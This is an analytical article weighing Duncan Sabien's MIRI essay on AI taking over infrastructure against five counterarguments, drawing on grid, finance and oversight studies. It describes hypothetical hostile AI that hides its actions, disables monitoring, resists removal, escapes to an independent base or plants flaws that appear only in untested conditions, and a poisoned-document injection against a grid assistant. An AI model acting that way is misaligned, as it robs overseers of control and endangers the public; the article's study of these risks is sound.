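# Five counterarguments to the risk of AI taking over infrastructure: exclusion, control, stopping, coordinated shutdown and timing

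## The takeover claim and the five replies to it

An AI takeover of infrastructure is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) comes to run power grids, payment systems, communications and similar services, and people can no longer take them back. In the version of the argument considered here, people hand these systems over voluntarily, one useful upgrade at a time, rather than losing them to an attack.

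Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly endanger life or the economy, such as power, water, finance, communications, transport, health care and defence. A power company or waterworks has two kinds of computing. Office computing handles bills, email and reports, while operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as those that open a valve or trip a breaker. A utility might use AI in either, and a mistake in a breaker setting matters far more than one in a draft report.

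An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools over many steps, rather than only answering questions. Many businesses already use agents, whose errors can do harm before anyone has a chance to notice them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises this problem for energy management and financial services in particular. Superintelligence, which is still only forecast, is AI that is much better than people at all intellectual tasks.

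### The claim

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay by the teacher and writer Duncan Sabien, states the argument compactly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of superintelligence, published it on 14 March 2025 in a series whose pieces give their authors' views, not those of the whole institute. Sabien's claim runs roughly as follows, in numbered premises:

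1. People give AI systems control over important parts of the economy and infrastructure, and do so gladly, because AI makes the work cheaper, faster and more reliable.
2. An AI with purposes of its own would therefore have no need to seize anything. It would already be running the systems that it could use.
3. There may be a narrow window in which people could take control back, but by default they miss it.

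Sabien concludes that superintelligences will probably be able to take over infrastructure for their own ends. He thinks they could at least use it to build power supplies and supply chains that no human supervises.

These premises need different kinds of evidence. We can check whether people are handing over control by looking at which AI systems utilities, banks and hospitals buy, and what they let those systems do. Once the handover has happened, and if the AI has purposes of its own, it follows almost by logic that it doesn't need to seize control. The claim that people will miss the window for reversing the handover is a forecast about politics and institutions. The takeover argument depends mostly on this forecast, because a handover that people can reverse at will is just automation.

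### Handover, accident and hostile action

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control roughly as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A rogue AI is an AI system responsible for a loss of control. Loss of control can happen in several ways, and arguments about takeover often don't distinguish between them.

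One way is gradual handover, in which people delegate more and more decisions to the AI until their own say is nominal. Neither they nor the AI intend any harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) follows the first International AI Safety Report in calling this handover passive loss of control, and attributes it to competitive pressure and strong trust in the AI's decisions.

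Accidental loss of control is faster and messier. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives the example of several AI systems that interact too quickly for people to oversee them, or that compete automatically for resources and drain a power supply or a financial market before anyone can step in. In hostile action, the AI works against the people trying to control it by hiding what it does, disabling the monitoring or resisting removal.

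Writers draw these boundaries in different places. Gruetzemacher classifies long-term overdependence as an accident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both the passive and the hostile kind, and adds the case of a person who deliberately releases a highly autonomous system. Separating handover from accident is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. The kind of accident Gruetzemacher describes ends when someone breaks the link between the systems, so it suits a circuit breaker, an automatic stop that people agree on in advance so that no one has to make a new decision when its trigger is met. A hostile AI would adapt to each countermeasure, so Gruetzemacher proposes a planned series of escalating steps against it. Neither remedy seems to suit slow handover well, because no single day differs enough from the day before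 to trigger a response.

Sabien's claim combines handover with hostile action. Handover puts the AI in a position that it then exploits if it has harmful purposes. Handover alone is not loss of control as long as people could still withdraw the AI without intolerable harm. It becomes loss of control at the point of no return, after which people can no longer take control back. That point may pass without any visible event.

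Some definitions of loss of control are much wider. CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, includes any AI system that fails to operate in line with its intended objectives. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically qualifies. Under these definitions loss of control is routine, and a long list of examples would tell us little about power grids. The narrow definition suits infrastructure better because the two sides disagree about how hard it would be to regain control. Its drawback is that by the time an event clearly meets it, it is too late to learn from that event without serious harm.

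### The five replies

Sabien expects five counterarguments, all of which he considers flawed. In plainer words:

1. People will not let AI get a foothold in crucial systems.
2. Where AI does get in, people will keep control of it and will not let it act on its own in ways they do not understand.
3. Where it does begin to act that way, people will stop it and remove it.
4. If they cannot remove it, they will coordinate on something more drastic, such as shutting down large parts of the power grid or the economy.
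5. They will do these things in time, and not at a point that later generations would judge too late.

Control is the fallback if exclusion fails, removal if control fails, and a coordinated shutdown if removal fails. Good timing is a condition on all four, since any of them is worthless if it comes too late. Sabien's claim therefore holds only if all four measures fail or come too late. On the face of it, this favours the defender, who needs only one to work in time, but how much depends on whether the measures would tend to fail together.

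Each reply can apply in part, and Sabien's wording ("to the extent that") allows for this. A government might keep AI out of nuclear command but allow it in water billing, and each exclusion would leave less for the later measures to do. The later measures also require greater sacrifices. Exclusion means forgoing a benefit people have not yet had, whereas a coordinated shutdown may mean turning off the power. The deadlines differ too. Exclusion has to come before adoption, removal before the AI can resist it, and shutdown before people depend on the systems so heavily that they will not accept the damage.

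The essay has no section on the third reply, that people will stop a misbehaving AI and remove it. Its numbered parts cover exclusion, control, coordinated shutdown and timing, so the part numbered 3 is about shutdown, not this reply. Sabien comes closest in an aside, saying that modern AI has nothing like an off switch and that it is unclear what would follow if a US president ordered every AI lab to close at once. But that aside is about stopping all AI. Removing one faulty system while everything around it keeps running is a smaller job, and probably the first thing any operator would try. This is a rather natural reply for the essay's opponents to make, and because the essay covers it so briefly, the evidence on it has to come from elsewhere.

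### What could happen and what to expect

Sabien complains that optimists treat something that could happen as what they should expect by default, though he does not call the replies silly. It is physically possible for AI developers to stop before their systems become too powerful to control. But he points out that hackers could also decide to leave a large bank alone, and few security consultants would advise the bank to rely on that. As a test, he suggests starting from the world as it is now and asking what you expect to happen if you "play the video forward" with no convenient miracles.

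The comparison with a bank comes from computer security, where practitioners speak of a "security mindset". *The Security Mindset* (2008), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes professionals who cannot walk into a store without noticing how they might shoplift. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that imagining attacks is the easier half of the skill, and that the harder half is finding the assumptions behind a claim of safety and removing as many as possible. In Yudkowsky's example, an ordinarily cautious programmer protects a file of passwords by hiding it, then encrypting it, then hiding the key. A better designer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a login against but cannot turn back into the password, so a thief who reads the file still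 cannot log in with what it contains.

Yudkowsky wants one main defence that simply works, with fallbacks behind it, and distrusts a series of weaker ones. The five replies do badly by that standard because they are a series of weaker defences, each of which assumes something about how people will behave under pressure. More constructively, the dialogue suggests that an AI should wait for an operator's "yes" before it uses a new ability, so that safety does not depend on the operator pressing a suspend button fast enough. This suggestion applies fairly directly to infrastructure.

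Still, the analogy supports a standard for when to rely on a defence, but not an estimate of how often the defence would fail. Leaving a bank vault open would be foolish even if nothing was stolen for a year. Someone could agree that nobody should count on any of the five replies and still think that one of them would probably work. Sabien's claim is about what is likely, so he also needs to estimate the chance that all five would fail. Banks also have long experience of thieves, while nobody has comparable experience of a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky's dialogue partly answers this by placing the danger less in an enemy as such than in any systematic pressure towards particular outcomes. Commercial competition is arguably such a pressure, since it rewards whoever finds where a rule against AI is weakest.

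In the takeover essay, Sabien calls the optimists' mistake a "fabricated option", a term from his older work *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options*. It means a choice that seems available only because the thinking behind it is loose. Sometimes the action itself is imaginary, and sometimes the action is real but its expected results are not. For example, a parent can forbid a friendship and expect the child to obey and trust them as much as before, but that usually won't happen. Sabien applies the term to the sentence "we can just shut it down". Servers and grids can be switched off, but he thinks quick, broad agreement to do so is imaginary.

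The label "fabricated" is easy to overuse. Sabien warns readers to treat a new term as a hypothesis about the case at hand, not a verdict. That seems right here, because calling a reply fabricated doesn't help until someone has shown which part of it is missing. Missing parts can also be built. Sabien predicts failure only "absent coordination structures that do not presently exist", and he wants the groundwork laid now. MIRI's main aim at the time was to persuade humanity to coordinate on stopping, which would make little sense if failure were certain. The prediction of a missed window is therefore conditional. New institutions or tested shutdown plans since March 2025 would weaken it, and deeper reliance on AI would strengthen it.

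### What the claim takes for granted

Sabien sets three subjects aside in the essay. The first is how AI systems improve from one generation to the next, perhaps beyond human control. The second is how they come to have goals that nobody intended, and why such goals would tend to be bad for people. The third is exactly how an AI that can send and receive text over the internet might escape and set up an independent base.

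That is a fair way to keep an essay short, but the conclusion depends on all three. If AI stopped improving, the AI that runs a grid would remain a fallible tool. If its goals were harmless, handover would leave society dependent on AI, but the AI would not try to exploit that dependence. And if it could not escape, cutting off its data centres would still work, though it would be disruptive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for the severe, hostile kind of loss of control: AI has the capabilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. Sabien's essay is almost entirely about access and opportunity. Experts disagree widely about the rest. Some experts cited in the report find even human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities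 or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. The report judged in February 2026 that existing systems fell short of the required capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* repeated that judgement in August, but noted that the evidence for such capabilities was growing.

MIRI defends some of the missing assumptions in other work. *The Problem* argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. It cites the board game Go, where within about a year programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to the best. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that MIRI's overall case depends heavily on very fast progress, and that the likelihood of takeover would be much harder to judge if there were a three-year window with nearly human-level systems.

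The speed of AI progress also affects the infrastructure argument. Handover takes time, because a hospital or a grid operator has to adopt the AI, rebuild its procedures around it and let the old skills lapse. If superintelligence followed human-level AI within months, AI might be running less of the infrastructure than Sabien supposes, but people would also have less time to react. Slower progress would deepen the reliance and give people longer to notice it. Sabien can partly answer this, because he thinks the handover begins with today's weaker systems. Once an organisation has connected one AI model to its equipment and records, it can swap in a stronger one with little effort.

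## Keeping AI out of critical systems

The most direct reply to Sabien is that the people in charge of critical systems need not start handing them over to AI. This works only if they see the danger, know where AI is being used, and have the authority to refuse it. They must also keep refusing after they have watched other companies, or other departments of their own company, save money with AI.

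How plausible this argument sounds depends on what counts as keeping AI out of critical systems. A control room could use a chatbot to find the right page of a manual or an AI program to open breakers, and hardly anyone would want the same rule for both.

### Degrees of presence

AI can be present in a critical system in at least five ways:

1. Advising. The AI reads data and makes suggestions, and a person decides what to do and does it.
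2. Writing the software. The AI writes code that will run the equipment, but is not itself running when the code does.
3. Acting under approval. The AI prepares a particular action, such as taking a power line out of service, and carries it out once a person agrees.
4. Acting alone. The AI changes settings or moves equipment without waiting for anyone.
5. Entering uninvited. The AI gets in through a security hole, either as an attacker's tool or in pursuit of purposes of its own.

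An operator can allow some of these routes and forbid others, except for uninvited entry, because a policy on AI won't stop an intruder. Writing the software is also unusual, because AI can shape everything the equipment does without being in the control room.

### Official limits

There is fairly good evidence that the people in charge see the danger. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises infrastructure operators on using AI in operational technology (OT). The agencies write that AI such as large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". AI may not be reliable enough to make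 critical decisions on its own, they explain, and it can hallucinate, producing plausible but false information that misleads an operator.

That wording is narrower than it may look, because "safety" means physical safety throughout the document. The sentence covers a decision about whether a boiler can take more pressure, but not one about when to service a generator. The agencies give milder advice about control in general. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, but don't tell them to prevent it, and they include advice for cases where AI is actively updating control logic. All of this is voluntary. The document is a guide to bringing AI in securely, so it is much stronger evidence that officials see the danger than that they want operators to keep AI out.

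One recommendation amounts to a useful kind of exclusion. The agencies prefer that the plant send its data out to an AI on another network, with no standing connection back in, and that a person decide whether to act on the AI's analysis. Because the AI has no way to act on the plant itself, this part of the defence does not depend on the AI being reliable or well-meaning. It is closer than a written policy to the sort of defence Yudkowsky wants, although an operator can still act on a bad recommendation.

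It is already too late to exclude some kinds of AI from critical systems. CISA and its partners note that some modern industrial controllers run small predictive models that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Few people worry that such models will take over anything. The exclusion argument is about general-purpose AI (language models and the agents companies build on them), which the agencies say is mostly in business networks for now.

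Rival governments have agreed on at least one exclusion. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no means of verification, and it leaves open how much AI may contribute to the warnings and analysis that leaders would rely on. It is also an unusually easy case, because the danger is obvious and no company loses sales by leaving the decision to people, whereas using AI in power grids and hospitals brings daily benefits.

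The European Union's AI Act is binding, unlike the guidance, but it regulates AI in infrastructure without excluding it. The Act treats AI as high-risk if its makers intend it as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, as the European Commission explains. Companies may sell and use high-risk AI if they manage its risks, document it and show that it conforms to the rules. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days before then moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028.

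The delay is partly because the technical standards for companies to follow are not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Even when fully in force, the rules will cover less than the list of sectors suggests. Under *Recital 55* of the Act, a safety component is one that directly protects the infrastructure or people's health and safety. The Commission's example is AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, which summarises the Commission's draft guidelines, calls the test a "narrow gateway". AI that forecasts demand or sorts maintenance requests would probably not meet the test,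 even if the grid came to rely on it.

### Slow adoption without a ban

Exclusion might also happen without anyone ordering it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations take up AI slowly where errors are dangerous. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This gap is relevant to exclusion because running a grid through an emergency is largely open-ended.

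The power industry is mostly cautious about AI, as people who make this argument would predict. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, did five years of research before it began forecasting demand with deep neural networks in October 2023, Verdict reports. In the United States, advocates of AI tools complain in E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient* that years of rejection by regulators have reduced interest in the tools. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, found that uneven and unauditable output was holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden's publication that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

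This kind of caution delays the use of AI more than it prevents it. An interviewee in the Verdict article expects Hydro-Québec to stop using its old forecasting model once it is confident in the new one. Organizations also don't always take such care when the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss a sepsis prediction tool that hospitals were already using when outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases.

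Companies' caution about AI would probably weaken at about the time it began to matter for a takeover. They keep today's AI away from their equipment largely because it makes mistakes, whereas Sabien is worried about AI that makes very few. More reliable output and better records would remove the objections Wilden describes, and operators would then need some other reason to refuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that organisations need years to rebuild their procedures even around an excellent tool. That seems right, but those years would help only if people used them to reduce the risk.

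### The California pilot

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, is an unusually clear example of AI entering a control room. Power companies must ask the operator before taking a line or generator out of service, and the operator's staff check that each request is complete and that the grid can spare the equipment. In 2025 the operator began a pilot of Genie, a tool that the software supplier Open Access Technology International (OATI) built on language models.

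In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, two of the operator's experts, explain that Genie looks for anomalies in new requests, identifies the parts of the grid they affect, and recommends next steps based on written procedures and similar past cases. To limit hallucination, it retrieves the relevant records and composes its answer from them. Genie's suggestions are only advisory and operators make the final decision, which puts it at the mildest of the five degrees.

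The operator went about this carefully. Latitude Media reported in July 2025 that OATI held listening sessions with more than 200 of its staff. Grid operators then tested four agents one at a time, because OATI did not want to release one giant system and check its accuracy afterwards. The models run in OATI's own data centres, so no data leaves its network.

About a year later the tool was in daily use. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro (2026) reports that Genie now analyses more than 500 of the next day's outage requests each night in under eight minutes, or about a second per request. Reviewing requests takes the operator's staff about 40 hours of work for each day of outages. Another agent monitors critical outages continuously and raises alerts. OATI has also added what it calls autonomous agents, which combine analysis, monitoring and advice and start work when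 an event triggers them. Reviewers still have final authority and can see the evidence behind each recommendation. Khuhro, an OATI executive, gives no error rate, so it is hard to tell how often Genie fails to flag a request that a person would have queried.

The pilot offers support to both sides. More than a year after it began, the AI still doesn't control any switches, as defenders of exclusion would hope. But it went from trial to nightly use in about a year, and people had larger plans for it from the start. According to Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power*, if Genie is successful, it could eventually trigger decisions to reroute power in real time.

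Restricting Genie to an advisory role may also limit it less than it seems to. Genie finishes its report before the reviewers start their day. They have 500 requests to get through, so a warning flag draws their attention to some requests, and the absence of one probably draws it away from others. Genie has no power to approve anything, but it already has some influence over what people look at.

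### Use elsewhere

Good figures on AI use across utilities in general are scarce, even for regulators. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026) reports that in September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI. The commission already knew of some uses, such as predicting outages and checking drone images for vegetation near equipment, but it said that the full extent "remains unclear". This counts against the premise that people can exclude AI, since a regulator can hardly keep AI out of the grid without knowing where it is.

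The same collection shows why keeping AI out is costly. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, wants better weather forecasts from Google's AI because a one-degree error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts. Buying emergency power to cover a shortfall can cost the utility up to $100,000 an hour. It also plans to have AI agents "execute multi-step processes autonomously". It declined to tell reporters which processes, but promised that people would remain accountable.

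In the survey behind IBM's *Utilities in the AI era*, 94% of utility executives expected AI to contribute significantly to revenue growth within three years. IBM sells AI, and the figure measures expected revenue growth, not use, but executives with this expectation are unlikely to favour a ban. Three US agencies helped write the December guidance, and the US government is also paying for AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

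Finance and health care have adopted AI more openly. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of UK financial firms said they used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The American Medical Association found that 66% of US doctors used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% the year before. Both surveys predate the wide use of agents, so today's figures are probably higher. The British figures nevertheless fit what the grid operators are doing, in that most organisations use AI in some form but very few let it act alone.

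### Whether the most capable AI will be everywhere

Sabien's main argument against exclusion, in the essay for MIRI, is that companies buy the best AI they can find or afford and switch when a better one appears. AI makes switching cheaper because it can handle much of the work of moving old data and software to a new system. The best AI does well at the widest range of tasks, so it also has the widest range of buyers. An AI able to threaten all of humanity would almost by definition be the most powerful one around, so it would probably already be running many parts of the economy and infrastructure. Sabien thinks people will not even try to keep such a system out, because they already profit from letting AI in.

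The argument is partly right, but the speed at which organizations adopt the best AI varies widely. A marketing department can switch to a new model in an afternoon, while Hydro-Québec spent five years on a forecasting tool. The most capable system could therefore be common in offices while control rooms run AI that is several years behind the frontier. A developer might also keep its strongest system for its own use, in which case the most capable AI would not be the most widely installed.

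Still, the lag could shrink suddenly. *GridMind*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, describes a grid assistant in which language models coordinate specialised agents. The assistant consistently gave correct results with several general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. This supports Sabien's point that a stronger model can easily replace one that is already connected, even if the first connection took years.

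GridMind also shows how a utility might limit the effects of such an upgrade. It only advises, and established engineering tools produce all its numerical results and check them before the operator sees anything. If utilities keep to that arrangement, a stronger model would give better advice without gaining any new power to act. Whether they keep to it depends on the third premise, that operators will go on refusing to give AI control even as the gains from doing so grow, and the evidence for that is thinner. No operator mentioned here has yet had to turn down an AI that was clearly better than its staff at running the equipment.

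### Entry by other routes

An operator that tries to exclude AI still has to deal with products that have it built in. CISA and its partners point out that some industrial devices now include AI that may need an internet connection to work. They tell operators to demand details of these features in contracts and to ask for the ability to switch them off. A large utility can probably insist on these terms, but a small waterworks that buys whatever its usual supplier offers may have little say.

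AI can also enter critical systems through employees. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) is a review by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, of how advanced AI changes security in critical infrastructure. It uses the term "shadow AI" for AI that staff use without approval or records, for instance when an engineer pastes a fault report into a public chatbot. The researchers judge that infrastructure organisations are adopting AI faster than methods for checking it are maturing. A ban might even make the problem worse if it leads staff to hide their use of helpful tools and offers no replacements.

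A utility that excludes AI can still be attacked with it. AI can help attackers find weaknesses and adapt their methods faster, and the agencies expect AI-enabled attacks on both office computing and operational technology to increase. Exclusion does leave a utility with fewer points of entry to defend, because each AI system adds connections and data sources that an attacker could corrupt. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a grid operator's AI assistant reads a document that an attacker has altered and recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, which a tired operator accepts. The assistant only gives advice, so even this limited use of AI carries some risk. Exclusion would prevent this accident, but it would not stop an AI from breaking in directly.

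### A utility that bans AI from its control room

A utility could ban AI from its control room, block chatbots on its network and disable the AI features in its equipment, yet still run control software that its supplier writes with AI. The ban would appear to be working at first, because the operators would see the same screens as before.

Using AI-written code in a power grid is safer in one important respect than putting an AI agent in the control room, because the AI is no longer involved once the supplier has delivered the code. The code cannot watch what the operators do and change its plans in response, as an agent could. The utility can run the code on test equipment before using it on the grid, and physical safeguards that do not rely on the software will still work if it fails. The utility's staff also keep making the decisions, so they stay in practice.

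The ban does much less to address flaws already in the code. The supplier's checks could miss an ordinary mistake or a flaw that an AI with harmful purposes had added deliberately. Ordinary mistakes are the more immediate worry. At the panel that Khuhro reports on, a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said that language models are strong at coding but prone to inventing kinds of grid data that do not exist, and that they sometimes ignore instructions. Tests will catch many such errors, but a deliberate flaw would be harder to find because the AI could make it appear only in conditions that testers were unlikely to try.

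After the first delivery, the AI can shape the system again through every software update. Refusing updates is not a safe alternative, because they also close security holes.

The utility would have difficulty even finding out about any of this. Most of the questions that CISA and its partners want operators to ask suppliers are about AI inside the product, such as where its models run. They also recommend asking for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Code that an AI wrote contains no AI, so it would look like any other item on the list. The utility would have to ask separately how the supplier writes and reviews its software, and would probably have to take the answer on trust.

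The utility could write its own control software, but few utilities have the staff for that. It could look for a supplier that doesn't use AI, but that supplier would have to charge more or deliver later than its competitors, and eventually there may be no such suppliers left. More realistically, the utility could have an independent party review the most dangerous parts of the code, and keep the final safety functions on simple equipment from a different maker. These measures would be worth taking whether people or AI wrote the software. Suppliers also sell the same code to many customers, so a single update could give all of them a serious flaw, including any that had banned AI. This is the problem a utility can do least about alone, but the same measures would protect against it.

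## Keeping control of AI that runs critical systems

Many operators that use AI, such as California's grid operator and Santee Cooper, would say they still control it. People use "control" to mean at least three different things, and how reassuring the operators' claim is depends on which one they mean.

### Three meanings of control

Suppose an AI that helps run a power grid proposes to switch off a transmission line for an hour. An engineer could have control over this in three senses:

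1. Understanding. The engineer knows why the AI chose this line and this hour, well enough to judge the choice.
2. Override. The engineer can cancel or reverse the action, whether or not they understand it.
3. Limits. The AI cannot switch off two lines at once, or any line that supplies a hospital, because its permissions or the equipment do not allow it.

Any one of these can exist without the others. For example, an investor who can't follow a fund manager's reasoning can still give the manager only $10,000. An engineer might understand an action perfectly but learn of it a minute too late to stop it.

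Human oversight means people who watch, approve or can override what an automated system does, so it covers the first two senses. Limits work even when nobody is watching. When people say that humans will stay in control of AI, they usually seem to mean oversight, and that depends on three premises:

1. Overseers understand enough to recognise a bad decision.
2. They have time to act on it.
3. Their organisations accept the cost of checking, even if others do not.

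Sabien disputes the first premise with two analogies in his essay for MIRI. A chess novice doesn't understand a grandmaster's moves, and a dog with an upset stomach could never work out that the remedy involves antibiotics and microscopes. He argues that people want a superintelligence to solve problems too complex for them, so they should expect not to understand some of its plans.

That seems right about understanding, but the premise requires less than understanding. An engineer can run a standard calculation to see whether switching off a power line would overload neighbouring lines, without knowing why the AI chose that line. But such checks cover only the dangers someone anticipated.

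### What checking costs

For the third premise, Sabien imagines two investment firms with equally powerful trading AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it. The other follows its AI blindly and makes far more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Sabien gives no profit figures, so here are some simple ones, with a third policy that he doesn't consider:

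| Policy | Trades a day | Average gain per trade | Daily gain before failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every trade | 40 | $100 | $4,000 |
| Check none | 1,000 | $90 | $90,000 |
| Check 40 and let 960 run | 1,000 | $90.40 | $90,400 |

Checking makes the average trade worth $10 more, because the team weeds out some bad ones, but the first firm makes 960 fewer trades a day. The second firm is therefore $86,000 a day ahead. It stays ahead as long as its expected daily loss from failures that checking would have prevented is below $86,000. One $8.6 million failure every 100 trading days would cancel the advantage.

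The third policy earns slightly more than either of the other two. The extra $400 a day would hardly pay for the team, but the policy could be worth far more if the 40 trades it checks are the ones that could ruin the firm.

The $86,000 threshold counts only the firm's own losses. Suppose that once every 1,000 trading days the second firm's AI goes badly wrong, which costs the firm $20 million and everyone else $100 million. The firm's expected loss is $20,000 a day, so it still nets $70,000 and has no reason to change. If we count everyone's losses, the expected loss is $120,000 a day against a gain of $90,000, so the slow firm would be better for society.

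Making the firm liable for all the damage would help only if it could pay. A firm with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss stops at $50,000 a day and skipping the checks is still profitable. Lawmakers can address this by requiring insurance, more capital, or safeguards before anything goes wrong. A rule that binds every firm also keeps a careful firm from losing business because of its care. The case for advance rules is stronger for infrastructure than for trading, since a long blackout could do more damage than any utility could pay for, and some of that damage would be deaths.

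Sabien generalises from the example that those who keep control of their AI "will be thoroughly outcompeted". This seems too strong for much of infrastructure. Households can't usually switch to another water company, and a grid operator doesn't lose customers by checking every request. Banks and telecoms companies are closer to the example because they compete for customers. But monopolies also have budgets and regulators who want lower bills, so they face some of the same pressure.

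### How well people check

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to discount signs that it is wrong. In a 1999 flying experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this result and a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

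More recent evidence on agents comes mostly from programming, where people already use them heavily. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic tests fail in two others, and had an error that the tests missed in the remaining two. Although the researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

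Time and programming skill both helped participants deal with the hidden errors. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the effect may be weaker than it looks. If the effect is real, it is a problem for control rooms, where a good AI would be right hundreds of times between failures.

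Approving an agent's actions one at a time seems to work even less well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

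An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making that check the default, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, fatigue from repeatedly clicking "yes" would explain the drop from 17% to 5%. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

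A quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that skips permission requests, according to Anthropic. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier study by the company, which found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. That figure rose above 40% with experience, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them were probably still overseeing the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

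Even an attentive overseer can make decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

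When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference on average.

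This is a problem for the reply that people will keep control, because human approval would start to reduce accuracy just as AI became good enough to run critical systems. An operator could then justify dropping the human check. But the experiments measured performance on tasks that researchers picked, mostly choices between fixed options. A grid operator wants a person present mainly for the rare case where the AI is disastrously wrong, and might accept a small loss in average accuracy for that protection. However, the experiments on hidden errors and dangerous commands suggest that people are not very good at catching those cases either.

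Overseeing an AI may also make people worse at overseeing it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who only approve an AI's work lose the skills they need to judge it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators out of practice when they are most needed. Their remedies include deliberate pauses in the software, rotating staff before they tire, and regular practice at the underlying work. Airlines and power companies already provide some of this practice with simulators.

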